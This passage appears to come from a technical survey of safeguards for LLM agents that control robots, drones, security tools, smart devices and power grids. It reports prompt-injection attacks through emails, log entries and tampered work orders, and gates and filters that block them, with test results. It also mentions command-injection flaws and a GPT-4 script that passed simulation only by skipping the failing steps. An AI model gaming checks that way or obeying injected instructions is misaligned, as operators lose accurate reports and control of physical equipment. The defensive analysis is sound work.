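Adding safety examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5-turbo's collision score to 95.05%. The examples helped less when the danger was unintended, such as when a user asked the drone to take off, fly above a car and land. Larger versions of CodeLlama refused more of the deliberate attacks, but the 13- and 34-billion-parameter versions performed almost the same on unintended harm.

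*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that current models refused 73% of harmful robot tasks when a user asked for them in text, but only 25% when they had to write programs in the style of Code as Policies, and 18% to 19% when they controlled the robot arm directly. For some tasks, models that refused most requests in text never refused when controlling the arm, even with the same list of objects, so missing information does not explain the difference. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials.

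Prompt injection also works on such systems. Li and colleagues describe ArmedAgent, a test of coding agents that control a robot arm. When harmful instructions arrived in digital material such as an email, 81.82% to 90.91% of the attacks on GPT-6 models succeeded, and no model refused.

### Dry runs in simulation

In a dry run, the program makes its usual calls, but a simulated device receives them. Some device protocols offer a dry run as an option for each command. A dry run of the whole program would show, before any water moved, that the tank would overflow at the 61st opening.

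Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, added a dry run to systems that write drone programs:

1. Software checks the program's syntax and whether the functions it calls exist. LLM agents check the order of the calls and whether the program covers every part of the mission.
2. The program flies a simulated drone, and the simulator records the flight.
3. For missions with a fixed route, ordinary code compares the flight with that route. For the others, an LLM compares it with the mission and a written description of the obstacles.
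4. After a failure at any stage, the generator receives an explanation and writes a new program, which starts again at the first check.

Across five kinds of mission, 151 of 293 programs passed the checks on their code, but 103 of those failed the later stages. Some programs that looked correct flew the aircraft into a building on the way to a delivery, or started a farm survey from the wrong edge of the field.

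With this process, 44 of 50 runs ended in an accepted program, compared with 17 of 50 when the generator had a single attempt. These figures count programs that AeroEval itself accepted, so they may be too high. In a separate test, AeroEval's LLM accepted three of 12 flights that an expert had rejected. The LLM judged distances to obstacles from a written description, and ordinary geometry code could do this more reliably. Astu and colleagues also flew three accepted missions on a small real drone, once each, after an expert had reviewed the programs, and all three succeeded.

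A simulation can differ from the real equipment. Li and colleagues cite a study in which programs succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulated copies of real tasks but only 62 of 80 on the real robot. In another study, a program that an AI agent had developed in simulation for plugging in a charger never worked on the real arms, because it failed to grasp the plug. If the simulated tank starts empty but the real one already holds 30 litres, a program that adds 40 litres would pass the dry run but spill 10 litres in the real run. The channel's limits therefore have to stay on during the real run.

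A program can also pass a dry run without carrying out the intended procedure. Li and colleagues describe an early OT-2 system that sent the simulator's errors back to GPT-4 for correction. For one long procedure, GPT-4 produced a script that ran without errors only because it avoided the operations that had caused them.

Simulating a robot's movements can miss mistakes in a program. For example, if the program reuses a pipette tip and contaminates a sample, the movements are still correct. *AEGIS* (2026) gives an LLM the program's code and 22 rules about laboratory tests, one of which requires a fresh tip between each sample and the control. Li and colleagues report that, on 24 programs, the LLM with the rules reached an adjusted F1 score of up to 0.968, compared with 0.741 for the rules alone and at most 0.909 for an LLM alone.

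The program that runs must also be the one that passed its checks. In a system for trapped-ion experiments, a call reaches the hardware only with a token tied to the call's exact contents. The system issues the token after the script has stayed within each device's limits in simulation, or after an operator has approved it.

Careful review is easier to justify for a program that will run many times. In the ACE-CaP-0 project, Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs on two real robot arms. The finished programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks, with no person or model involved. When a program no longer changes, an engineer can read it once, test it thoroughly and refuse to run any other version.

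*Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes an AI-written control station for drones and calls testing AI-generated code an open problem. The researchers kept a separate radio transmitter at hand so that a person could take over the aircraft.

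## A security-response agent that picks from a fixed list of commands

A model does not need to write a program when a job calls for only a few kinds of action. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a security system in which an LLM reads alerts about possible intrusions but never writes shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system. The LLM picks an action from a fixed list and supplies a target, such as an address to block, and ordinary code builds the command.

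The system does part of the work of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for intruders. A small program on each computer sends log entries to a central server, called the manager, which groups related alerts into incidents and gives them to the LLM with an extract from the log. Intruders write part of that log. For example, when a login fails, the log may keep whatever user name the intruder typed, so hostile text can reach the model without an email or document.

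Koutidis and colleagues suggest the design would also suit industrial plants, where a wrong response could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller, but they have tested it only on alerts from ordinary computers and web traffic.

### From an alert to a command

The list has six actions: block an IP address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a custom script from a template. To block an address, the model might return this:

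```
{"action": "block_ip", "target": "203.0.113.7"}
```

The manager has templates for each operating system. A simplified one for Linux, which makes the firewall drop everything that arrives from the address, would be:

```
iptables -A INPUT -s {target} -j DROP
```

The manager makes three checks before the command leaves for the affected computer:

1. **The action is on the list.** A request to reboot the computer fails here.
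2. **The target matches the pattern for that action.** An ordinary (IPv4) address is four numbers from 0 to 255 with dots between them. An address followed by a semicolon and more text fails.
3. **The finished command is clean.** The manager fills in the template, then confirms that the command uses only approved programs and that it contains no separators or other characters with a special meaning to the shell.

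These checks prevent classical command injection in the blocking command. The pattern allows only digits and dots, which can't end a command or start another, so the model can change the address but not the command's structure.

The pattern has to match the whole target, because one that matches an address anywhere in the text would accept whatever follows it. It should also exclude address ranges unless somebody needs them, since a single range can cover the entire internet.

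### Cooldowns, batch limits and the log

The manager also limits how often it acts. After a rule triggers an action against a target, a cooldown temporarily stops that rule from acting on the same target again. A batch limit caps the number of actions the manager takes each time it checks for new alerts.

The cooldown does little against a flood of alerts that each name a different address, so the batch limit is the only remaining defence. If the limit were ten actions a minute, an attacker who forged enough alerts could still get 600 addresses blocked in an hour. As with the water tank, the system needs a total budget as well as a rate limit, and a person should investigate once the budget runs out.

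For each incident, the manager records every command, the model's reasons and the result. If the system blocks the wrong addresses, someone can use this log to find and unblock them. The log can't restore a deleted file, so a cautious owner might take deletion off the list and rely on quarantine, which is reversible.

### One string or a list of arguments

File names are harder to check than addresses. Linux allows almost any character in a file name, including a semicolon, so a pattern that accepts every legal name also accepts command separators. The scan of the finished command would catch the semicolon, but the system could not then quarantine a malicious file with that name.

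A better method is to keep the program and its arguments apart:

```
run("quarantine " + filename)     # one string, which a shell splits up
run(["quarantine", filename])     # a list, with no shell involved
```

In the list version, a semicolon is an ordinary character in the file's name. Python's documentation, quoted in the Python bug tracker (2019), states that all characters can safely be passed to a program this way. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, issued with the FBI in July 2024, recommends the list version when no library function can do the task, and suggests that manufacturers automatically reject new code that uses the string version.

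Windows batch files are an exception. According to the Python developers' discussion *subprocess.Popen on a Windows batch file always acts as if shell=True*, Windows starts a batch file through its command shell even when the programmer passes the command as a list.

The list version also can't prevent the receiving program from misreading an argument. MITRE's *CWE-88* gives the example of a file-listing tool that allows only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in a name. If the name begins with a hyphen, the listing program treats it as a set of options and may show far more than the user should see. Requiring a letter or digit at the start fixes this. Similarly, the pattern for the action that kills a process should accept only positive whole numbers, because Linux treats process number −1 as every process that the sender is allowed to stop.

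A search for separators misses both faults, because a hyphen isn't a separator. MITRE considers such searches useful mainly for detecting attacks, and advises decoding text to its final form before checking it. Otherwise, an encoded separator could pass the check and be decoded afterwards.

### What hostile text can still change

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this design an action selector and compare the model to a switch that chooses among predefined commands. They describe such agents as immune to prompt injection, but only if the model gets no results back and never reads untrusted data. The security-response agent has to read untrusted data, because the evidence of an attack is in the log, so hostile text can still influence which action the model picks and which target it names.

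Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Blocking an address can have such effects, so under this rule, something outside the model must decide whether to run the command.

Koutidis and colleagues added a proxy between the manager and the model to catch hostile text before it reaches the model. The proxy makes one extra LLM call to look for instructions in the log text and another to look for leaked data in the answer. They tested it on 200 hostile log records and 1,000 ordinary log lines. Without the proxy, the model recognised 25.0% of the hostile records. The proxy raised this to 94.5%, with one false alarm, but the median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. When a smaller model sorted the records first, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but the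 share caught fell to 58.0%.

These figures measure the proxy, not the closed list. They are also weak evidence about wrong responses, because the hostile records were mostly requests for harmful content, taken from public test collections and placed inside log entries. A forged entry that only names an innocent address contains no instruction for the screen to find.

A second test came closer to the question. Koutidis and colleagues simulated three intrusions, which produced 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions:

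| Simulated intrusion | Suitable action | What the model proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated password guessing | Block the address | 36 blocks, all with the right address |
| A program that gives the intruder remote control | Kill the process | 1 kill, with the wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | Disable the user | 4 address blocks, no account disabled |

The system held all 41 actions for manual approval and ran none of them. In the remote-control case, the model took the target from the wrong field of the alert. Koutidis and colleagues explain that the manager would have refused this command because the target did not fit the pattern. If the wrong field had contained a plausible process number, the command would have passed the check.

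They also count the account case as a success for the closed list, since the model stayed within the permitted actions. All four commands were well formed, but the intruder could still have logged in again from another address. One of the password-guessing alerts contained injected instructions, and the model still responded correctly, though one alert is too little evidence to show that it usually would.

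### A valid address that nobody should block

A wrong target can pass all three checks even when there is no attack. Suppose a plant's on-call engineers connect from home through a remote-access gateway, a server that forwards all their traffic from its own address, 10.20.0.5. If one engineer mistypes a password eight times, the log shows eight failed logins from 10.20.0.5. This looks just like password guessing, so the model proposes blocking that address.

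Blocking is on the list of actions, 10.20.0.5 is a well-formed address, and the finished command contains one approved program and no separators. Once it runs, the engineers cannot reach the blocked computers from home, and this could happen on a night when a pump fails. An intruder who can write log entries could cause the same lockout deliberately.

MITRE illustrates the difference with a field that should hold a colour. The word "boat" passes a check on characters because it contains only letters, but it isn't a colour. Likewise, the manager needs to check whether it may block an address as well as whether the address is correctly formatted.

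Koutidis and colleagues based their manager on the open-source systems Wazuh and OSSEC, both of which can keep a list of addresses that automatic responses must never block. Wazuh's *Blocking attacks with Active Response* explains how to set up this list. OSSEC's default list contains only the computer itself and its name servers, so the owner would have to add the gateway. Koutidis and colleagues do not describe such a list in their design.

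A never-block list, like Google's list of excluded home devices, protects only what someone remembered to include. Nobody can list attackers' addresses in advance, but the manager can refuse to block any address inside the organisation's own network. That protects the gateway even if nobody listed it. The list is still useful for outside addresses the organisation depends on, such as a supplier's server.

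The drawback is that the system can no longer cut off an infected computer inside the network without a person's approval. The owner can list each account and machine that the system is permitted to target. In a plant, that list might include office laptops but leave out the emergency administrator's account and the programmable logic controllers.

### When the device interprets the text again

Even a permitted action with a correct pattern can lead to command injection if another program later interprets the argument. This happened in Wazuh, which by default runs only the response programs in one folder. According to *CVE-2023-50260 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, one of those programs checked its argument wrongly. It was supposed to add an address to a file of blocking rules, but it would write any text there, and a rule in that file can contain a command.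 Someone who could insert events into Wazuh's response queue could therefore run commands with full administrator rights. Version 4.7.2 fixed the flaw.

The second interpreter can also be inside a physical device. Hastings (2024), a security tester at IBM, found one in the Atlona AT-OME-MS42, a switcher that sends video from several sources to the screens in a meeting room. Its web interface has a field for the name of the time server that sets the device's clock. The device's firmware (built-in software) pastes that name into a command that the operating system runs. An attacker with a login to the web interface can use a separator in the name to start a second command, which runs with full administrator rights.

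If an assistant could set this switcher's time server as one of its listed actions, the model would put the server name in its own JSON field and the manager would pass it on as a separate argument. The firmware would then join the name and the command into one string, so keeping them separate until then would not prevent command injection if the manager accepted any text as a server name.

Server names need only letters, digits, dots and hyphens, so the manager could use a stricter pattern that refuses all other characters and requires a letter or digit at the start. This would protect even an unpatched switcher from commands that come through the manager, but not from someone who logs in to the web interface directly. Fixing the flaw completely requires new firmware that passes the name as a separate argument.

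Such firmware can be slow to arrive. Hastings reported the flaw to Atlona in March 2024, and it was still unpatched when IBM published the findings that August. NVD's *CVE-2024-30167 Detail* (2026) did not appear until May 2026. Some devices never get a fix. *Negative Exposure* (Lefton and Cashdollar, 2025) reports a similar flaw in the time-server field of Edimax network cameras. Botnets (networks of hijacked devices) had been trying to exploit it since at least May 2024, using the cameras' default passwords. The manufacturer has retired the model and will not update it.

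A security-response agent could easily miss an attack on one of these devices, because the agent depends on a program installed on each computer. Hastings points out that such devices often give their owners no access to the operating system, so the program can't be installed. In one organisation, Hastings found more than 100 video encoders of a model with a similar flaw. Owners can limit the danger by changing default passwords and keeping these devices on a separate network that only the manager can reach.

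## A protocol that checks units, ranges and permissions for small devices

The security-response agent had only six actions, so its designers could write the rules for each one by hand. Homes and laboratories contain many kinds of small device, each with its own commands that need rules. The Device Context Protocol (DCP), a draft from May 2026, gives those rules a standard form. Each device comes with a file that lists its commands and their limits. A gate on a nearby computer checks every call from the model against that file before sending anything to the device.

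DCP is for devices that run on microcontrollers, single-chip computers that can cost about a dollar. *Device Context Protocol*, the paper that proposes it, estimates that a minimal MCP server needs 80 to 120 KB of program code, while many cheap microcontrollers have only 32 to 64 KB of flash to store it. DCP therefore keeps MCP on the computer. The gate looks like any other MCP server to the assistant and passes accepted calls to the device in a compact binary format.

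### What a device declares

DCP calls the file a manifest. A simplified entry for a lamp would be:

```
name: set_brightness
params:
  level: { type: float, unit: percent, range: [0, 100] }
capability: lamp.write
dry_run: true
```

The entry declares a level from 0 to 100 percent, names the permission a caller needs (`lamp.write`), and records that the lamp can predict the command's result without carrying it out. The command describes what the lamp should do. Device Context Protocol's *DCP* (2026), the project's page in the Python package index, contrasts this with letting a model set the electrical output of a numbered pin, where a wrong number could drive the wrong component.

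In the *Device Context Protocol* specification, a unit is free-form text that the gate may show to the model. The call carries a number without a unit, so the gate cannot check the unit against the manifest. The declaration helps the model choose the right number, but only the range check can reject a wrong one. The paper's claim that declaring units removes a whole class of errors, such as the Fahrenheit request in the heating example, is therefore too strong.

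For example, if a model writes 0.5 to mean half, the gate accepts it as half a percent and the lamp goes almost dark. In a field that runs from 0 to 1, writing 50 to mean half would fail the range check.

The gate also checks only the limits written in the manifest. The project's own lamp has no range for its second parameter, the fade time in milliseconds, so a fade lasting a week would pass. The paper describes the permission field as mandatory, but the specification makes it optional. Someone who installs a device should therefore check its manifest for missing fields.

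### One call, check by check

Suppose a resident says, "Dim the kitchen lamp to half."

1. **Command name.** The model calls `set_brightness` with a level of 50. The gate finds that name in the lamp's manifest.
2. **Permission.** The gate checks the capability token for the session. The token must have a valid signature, must not have expired and must list `lamp.write`.
3. **Parameters.** The level is a number between 0 and 100. The model did not give a fade time, so the gate fills in the default of zero. It would refuse a parameter that the manifest doesn't mention.
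4. **Sending.** The gate packs the call into 19 bytes, compared with about 180 for the same call in MCP's JSON. Six of those bytes are a header with the protocol version, the kind of message, a sequence number and a number that stands for the command.
5. **Action.** The lamp looks up the command number, changes its brightness and replies.

If the call fails one of the first three checks, the lamp receives nothing and the model gets an error. Other calls to the same lamp would turn out as follows:

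| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `set_colour`, which the manifest does not list | Refused |
| `reboot`, with a token for `lamp.write` only | Refused |
| `set_brightness` with a level of 500 | Refused |
| `set_brightness` with a level of 0.5, meaning half | Accepted as half a percent |
| `set_brightness` with a level of 0, when the resident asked for 50 | Accepted |

### Permissions that expire

A capability token is a short text with a list of permissions, an expiry time and the name of a session, followed by a signature. The gate calculates the signature from the text and a secret key. If someone adds a permission to the list, the signature no longer matches, so the assistant application can carry the token but cannot give itself more permissions. Anyone who can read the key can issue new tokens, so the key has to stay where the model's programs cannot read it.

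Device Context Protocol's *DCP recipes* describes how to use tokens to control access to a door lock. The recommended setup lets the assistant read the lock's state but not unlock the door. To allow an unlock, the owner issues a token with the `lock.admin` permission. In the example, the token expires after five minutes. This is more flexible than Google's exclusion of locks from the Gemini app, because the owner can grant access for as long as a visitor needs it.

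Expiry limits how long a token works, but not how often or for what purpose. For those five minutes, the assistant can unlock the door any number of times. If it reads a hostile email during that time, an unlock command that came from the email would pass. The paper acknowledges that tokens cannot limit a permission to certain parameter values or a certain rate. A token that allowed valve openings would have allowed all 100 openings in the tank program.

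The manifest can mark a command as idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. Setting a lamp to 50% twice leaves it at 50%, but telling a motor to advance 100 steps twice moves it 200 steps. The model can use the mark to decide when it is safe to retry a call that got no reply. The mark is only a hint, so the gate would still forward a second motor command.

### Dry runs and signed messages

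One bit in the header of a DCP message requests a dry run, in which the device predicts the result of a command without changing anything. In the project's examples, a motor at position 1234 replies that a move would take it to position 2700, and the lock replies that it would change from locked to unlocked. The model may request a dry run from the lock without having permission to unlock it.

The accuracy of the prediction depends on the device's firmware. The specification forbids side effects during a dry run, but the gate cannot confirm that the device complied. The model can also make the real call without a dry run, and the gate does not compare the predicted result with a safety limit. The model receives the prediction and decides what to do next, so a misled model can ignore it.

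In DCP's basic form, the device trusts every message it receives, like the unprotected Modbus controllers in a plant, so anyone who can send messages on the same cable or through the same message server could bypass the gate. For shared connections like these, the paper recommends a second secret key shared by the gate and the device. The gate adds a 16-byte authentication code to each message, and the device rejects messages with a wrong code. The added code brings the brightness call to 35 bytes.

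Messages contain no marker to show whether they should have a code because, according to the paper, an attacker could change the marker and get the device to accept an unsigned message. The owner therefore has to configure both ends the same way. The code does not show that a message is new, and the specification has no rule for rejecting repeats.

### Replaying 675 calls

DCP's gate was tested on a lamp with three commands, which set its brightness, changed its label and rebooted it. Five models each received 60 hostile prompts three times. The prompts covered six categories: out-of-range values, confused units, wrong data types, commands that do not exist, attempts to use a command without permission, and prompt injection. The prompt injection category used seven attack templates adapted from *AgentDojo*, the benchmark that other researchers ran against CaMeL.

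The models were DeepSeek V3, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, GLM-4-32B and MiniMax M2.5. They produced 675 calls that software could parse. The author then gave the same calls to four validators and counted how many each one refused:

- **DCP**, using its real gate.
- **Plain MCP**, using a tool schema.
- **IoT-MCP**, the system that Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *IoT-MCP*, built to connect LLMs to sensors on microcontrollers.
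- **OpenAPI**, a standard format for describing web services, with declared ranges, text patterns and permissions.

The models called `reboot` 138 times in response to the permission prompts. DCP and OpenAPI rejected all 138, while plain MCP and IoT-MCP rejected none.

For the 160 prompt-injection calls, the results were:

| What the model called | Calls | Refused by DCP | Refused by plain MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
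| `set_label`, with the attack text as the label | 153 | 118 | 0 |
| `reboot`, as the attack text demanded | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 160 | 125 (78%) | 2 (1%) |

Plain MCP stopped two reboots only because the models had added arguments to a command that takes none.

DCP and OpenAPI each refused 11% of the calls from out-of-range prompts and 6% of those from unit-confusion prompts. Most of the other calls didn't need refusing, because the models had already corrected the values. When a prompt asked for a brightness of 200, the models usually sent 100, and when a prompt asked for "half", they usually sent 50.

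A figure caption in the paper still gives DCP's refusal rate for prompt injection as 50% instead of 78%. The older number comes from a smaller run of 295 calls from two models, described in Device Context Protocol's *v0.3.1* (2026). In that run, DCP first refused 30% of the injection calls because its manifests had no way to limit text. The author added a maximum length and a pattern of permitted characters, then replayed the same calls, and DCP's rate rose to 50%, the same as OpenAPI's.

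OpenAPI's rate also rose from 50% to 78% between the two runs, which suggests that the increase came from the different calls rather than a better gate. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how DCP would perform against other attacks.

### What the refusals measure

The gate scored perfectly on reboots because the token did not include permission to reboot, so it would have refused any number of these calls from any model. This protection is useful because it does not depend on recognising an attack, but we can learn little from this result about a home where the assistant sometimes needs to reboot a lamp.

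If the owner added that permission to the token, the gate would accept the 138 reboots. It would also accept five of the seven reboots that came from prompt injection, and refuse the other two for their extra arguments. Most of the successful attacks would then reach the lamp, but the overall refusal rate for prompt injection would fall only from 78% to 75%, because most of those refusals concerned labels.

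Refusing a label can still prevent harm. The project's example limits a label to 64 characters and allows only letters, digits, spaces and a few punctuation marks. It excludes semicolons, so an accepted label could not add a second command in a language like the toy heating controller's. But a short, plain sentence would pass, and another model could later read it as an instruction.

The gate's limits also have to match what the device can handle. A 40-character label would pass the gate, but the specification's firmware format covers text of up to 23 bytes, so the result would depend on how the firmware treats longer text.

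OpenAPI did as well as DCP in every category. The improvement over plain Model Context Protocol (MCP) therefore comes from declaring limits and permissions, whichever protocol is used. MCP tool schemas can also express ranges and text patterns, and the specification lets a server list only the tools that a caller's permissions allow, so a well-written MCP server could hide `reboot` from the assistant. The "plain MCP" server in the test used none of these features.

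The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, makes a similar point using the example of a bank transfer. An illegal high-value payment gets through if the tool schema only describes its fields in words, but can be rejected if the schema declares constraints.

MCP does not require tool authors to declare what a command may do, although optional labels can mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explained in March that assistant applications must treat these labels as hints unless they trust the server, because a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. They recommend enforcing guarantees by other means, such as network controls or a sandbox. DCP's permission field is stronger because the gate enforces it, but the gate still relies on the manifest being correct. If a manufacturer gives `unlock` the same permission as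 reading the lock's state, any assistant that can read the state can also unlock the door.

IoT-MCP is also a weak baseline for device control. Yang and colleagues connected 22 kinds of sensor with commands that only request readings, and left devices that act on the world for later work. They therefore had little reason to make their system check who was allowed to send commands such as rebooting a lamp.

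The experiment did not include closed frontier models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. They might obey fewer injected instructions, but the gate would still treat a given call the same way. A more important limitation is that the author replayed identical calls through all four validators, so the test could not show whether a model makes fewer unit errors when it can read the unit in the manifest.

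### The cost on a small chip

On an ESP32, a common microcontroller, DCP adds 27.6 KB of flash and 0.6 KB of working memory. The author had aimed for less than 16 KB of flash but set that target before adding the code that authenticates messages. On the smallest chips the paper considers, which have 32 KB of flash, DCP would leave only 4.4 KB for everything else. The author has run DCP only on two ESP32 boards.

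The paper compares the 0.6 KB with IoT-MCP's peak of 74 KB. This exaggerates the difference, because the 0.6 KB covers DCP's own code and data, whereas the 74 KB is the memory the system uses while running. Yang and colleagues found that their microcontroller already used 51 KB when idle, mostly to keep its network connection open. The complete DCP lamp program uses 22.7 KB and communicates over a serial cable.

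The checks cause no measurable delay. A call and its reply took a median of 15.60 milliseconds with DCP and 15.59 with a bare JSON format on the same board. This is expected because the token and manifest checks run on the computer and the serial connection accounts for nearly all of the time.

The same division of work weakens the paper's claim that DCP matches OpenAPI with a thousandth of the memory. In the test, both validators ran on the computer, so an owner could keep OpenAPI rules there and still send the lamp short messages. DCP's practical advantage is that one manifest supplies the rules, the tool description for the model and the command numbers for the firmware, so they are less likely to be inconsistent.

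### Matter and the Web of Things

In Matter, an industry standard for smart-home devices, the device itself checks permissions. Nordic Semiconductor's *Access Control Guide* explains that each device keeps a list of who may do what, with four levels of privilege: view, operate, manage and administer. An entry can cover a single function, such as dimming. The device refuses a command if the caller lacks permission to give it, even if the caller is on the home network.

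If an attacker took over the computer running DCP's gate, every device behind it would accept the attacker's commands. In a Matter home, an attacker who took over a computer would have only the privileges that each device had given it, unless it were also the administrator, which can change those privileges.

Matter needs more from the device. Manufacturers also have to fit their products into its categories and have them certified, which suits homemade or unusual hardware poorly. Its permission lists don't protect against a hostile calendar invitation that misleads an assistant with permission to operate a lock.

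The World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) Web of Things standardises how devices are described. *Web of Things (WoT) Thing Description 1.1* is an established version of the format. The DCP paper cites version 2.0 as a finished standard, but according to W3C's *FPWD Request for Web of Things (WoT) Thing Description 2.0*, that version was due to appear only as a first public draft in September 2025. A description enforces nothing unless software checks calls against it. DCP's author plans a converter that would turn these descriptions into manifests, so that owners of existing devices would not have to rewrite the rules.

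*HACP* (Sun, 2026) also proposes a checked interface, in this case between AI agents and the sensors, files and electrical connections of small computers. Both HACP and DCP are drafts, and as of November 2026, DCP's latest release was from May. For now, a builder can get most of the benefit by checking ranges, text patterns and permissions in an ordinary MCP server, and adding message authentication where other people can reach the connection to the device.

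## Simulating a power-grid command before releasing it

The DCP manifest can state that a lamp's brightness runs from 0 to 100 because that limit never changes. A fixed range can't show whether it is safe to open a power line (take it out of service), because that depends on how much power the other lines are carrying at that moment. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) proposes a gate that runs a consequence check instead. When the LLM proposes a command, the gate calculates the state the grid would be in afterwards and releases the command only if that state meets every stated limit.

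Rafy gives the example of a tampered work order that tells an AI assistant to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The line exists and the command is well formed, so schema validation passes it. But opening the line shifts its power onto other lines and may overload one of them.

### Predicting the state of the grid

The LLM can choose among four commands: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the load at a bus, or do nothing. A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect. The LLM has no credentials for the equipment, so its commands have to go through the gate.

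After checking the command's fields, the gate applies the command to a copy of the current grid state and solves a DC power flow, a common simplification of how power spreads through a network. In this model every bus has a voltage angle, and the power on a line depends on the difference between the angles at its two ends:

```
flow on a line = b × (angle at one end − angle at the other)
```

The number b, the line's susceptance, measures how readily the line carries power. At every bus, the power that generators supply minus the power that customers use must equal the power that leaves on the lines. For a whole grid, Rafy writes this as two matrix equations:

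```
p = Aᵀ B A θ          f = B A θ
```

Here p lists the net power at each bus, θ the angles and f the flows. A records which lines join which buses, and B holds the susceptances. The gate starts with p, solves for θ and then calculates f. This is fast because the equations are linear. On a grid of 14 buses, the whole check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds.

### The release rule and its guarantee

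The gate compares the predicted state with a safe set S, which contains every state x that meets four conditions:

```
C(x) = 1                        the grid is connected and solvable
|flow_k(x)| ≤ rating_k          for every line k
min_g ≤ output_g(x) ≤ max_g     for every generator g
L(x) ≤ L_max                    for disconnected load
```

In words, no part of the grid is cut off, no line carries more than its rating, every generator stays within its range, and the disconnected load stays within two budgets, one for all customers and one for critical ones. The release rule for a command a in the current state x is then:

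```
G(x, a) = 1   if a passes schema validation and predict(x, a) is in S
G(x, a) = 0   otherwise
```

The gate releases the command only when G is 1. Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside S, given three assumptions:

1. **Every request to the equipment passes through the gate.** The assistant has no other route, such as an engineer's account.
2. **The equipment carries out only released commands.** A breaker that also obeys forged messages would violate this.
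3. **The prediction is exactly right** for every quantity that the limits mention.

The gate releases a command only if the predicted state is in S. If the prediction is exact, the real state is also in S, since no other command could have interfered. This proof does not depend on the LLM, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker controls every word the LLM writes. An owner can satisfy the assumptions about routes with careful engineering, but no model of a real grid is exact.

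### Opening one line of three

Suppose three identical lines join three buses in a triangle. A generator at bus 1 supplies 90 MW to customers at bus 3. The power flows both directly and through bus 2. The route through bus 2 has two lines, so each has half the angle difference of the direct line and carries half as much power. The direct line therefore carries 60 MW and the other route 30 MW.

If the assistant proposes opening the direct line, all 90 MW has to go through bus 2. The gate's decision depends on the ratings in its model:

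| Rating in the model | True rating | Predicted flow | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 MW | 70 MW | 90 MW | Refuse | The grid stays as it was |
| 100 MW | 100 MW | 90 MW | Release | The remaining lines stay within their rating |
| 100 MW | 80 MW | 90 MW | Release | Two lines carry 10 MW too much |

In the last row, the gate follows its rule and still releases an unsafe command. The overloaded lines heat up, and if protective equipment disconnects either of them, bus 3 loses its entire supply.

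### Four policies, 1,000 commands

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test grid with five generators and 20 lines. Each of 1,000 trials varied the customers' demand and proposed one command. The proposals came from a random source, not an LLM. Rafy configured it to pick an unsafe command with a probability of 84% in 500 "attacked" trials and 6% in 500 ordinary ones. Four policies then handled the same commands. Rafy reports the attacked trials and the totals, and the last column is the difference:

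| Policy | Unsafe commands released, attacked trials | Unsafe commands released, ordinary trials |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 421 | 40 |
| Schema validation | 421 | 40 |
| Text filter | 210 | 40 |
| Simulation gate | 0 | 0 |

Schema validation made no difference because every proposal was well formed. The text filter checked for four visible signs of injected instructions, so it missed disguised instructions and those in retrieved documents. It also released all 40 unsafe commands in the ordinary trials, which contained no hostile text. The simulation gate blocked all 461 unsafe commands, 66 of which would have cut off part of the grid.

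The figure of 421 reflects the 84% setting, so it does not estimate how often an attacker could mislead a real model. The zero needs similar care, because the gate and the scoring used the same grid model, state and limits. The scoring counted a command as unsafe exactly when the gate's own calculation would refuse it. The zero and the finding that the gate never refused a safe command therefore confirm that the software implements its rule correctly.

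### Errors in loads and line ratings

In a more informative experiment, Rafy left the gate's model unchanged but scored the commands against a grid with different loads or lower line ratings. The table gives the share of unsafe commands that the gate accepted:

| Size of error | Loads wrong by up to this much | True ratings lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
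| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Load errors did less damage than rating errors because some buses used more power than the gate assumed and others used less, so the errors partly cancelled out, while the rating errors all went in the dangerous direction. The 30.09% figure also depends on line ratings that Rafy invented for the test. Each rating was the larger of 25 MW and 1.35 times the line's normal flow, so a 20% cut left the busier lines rated only 8% above their normal flow. Results on a real grid could be better or worse.

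The ratings of real lines can be wrong. A line sags as it heats up, so its rating depends partly on its height above the ground. *Consideration of Actual Field Conditions in Determination of Facility Ratings* (2010), a warning from NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of North America's grid, describes an owner who surveyed its lines with lasers after a fault. The survey found more than 100 previously undetected clearance problems, and the owner adjusted the ratings of many lines. NERC warned that differences between designs and field conditions could be "both significant and widespread".

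A safety margin would help guard against overstated line ratings in the model, but it would also block some safe commands. If the gate in the three-bus example allowed only 80% of each modelled rating, it would block a command that put 90 MW on a line modelled at 100 MW, whether or not that rating was correct.

### When the agent and the gate trust the same false data

A margin is much less useful if an attacker can falsify the data the gate uses. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested this on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. An agent asks to let some of them export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. The request is unsafe if the voltage would rise above 1.05 times its nominal value.

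The gate in this study solves an AC power flow, which includes voltages, and runs the usual statistical tests for bad data. However, it takes the grid's current state partly from the solar installations' reports, which arrive through the manufacturers' cloud services. An attacker who controls those reports can make the voltage look lower than it is. The agent and the gate then agree because they use the same false data.

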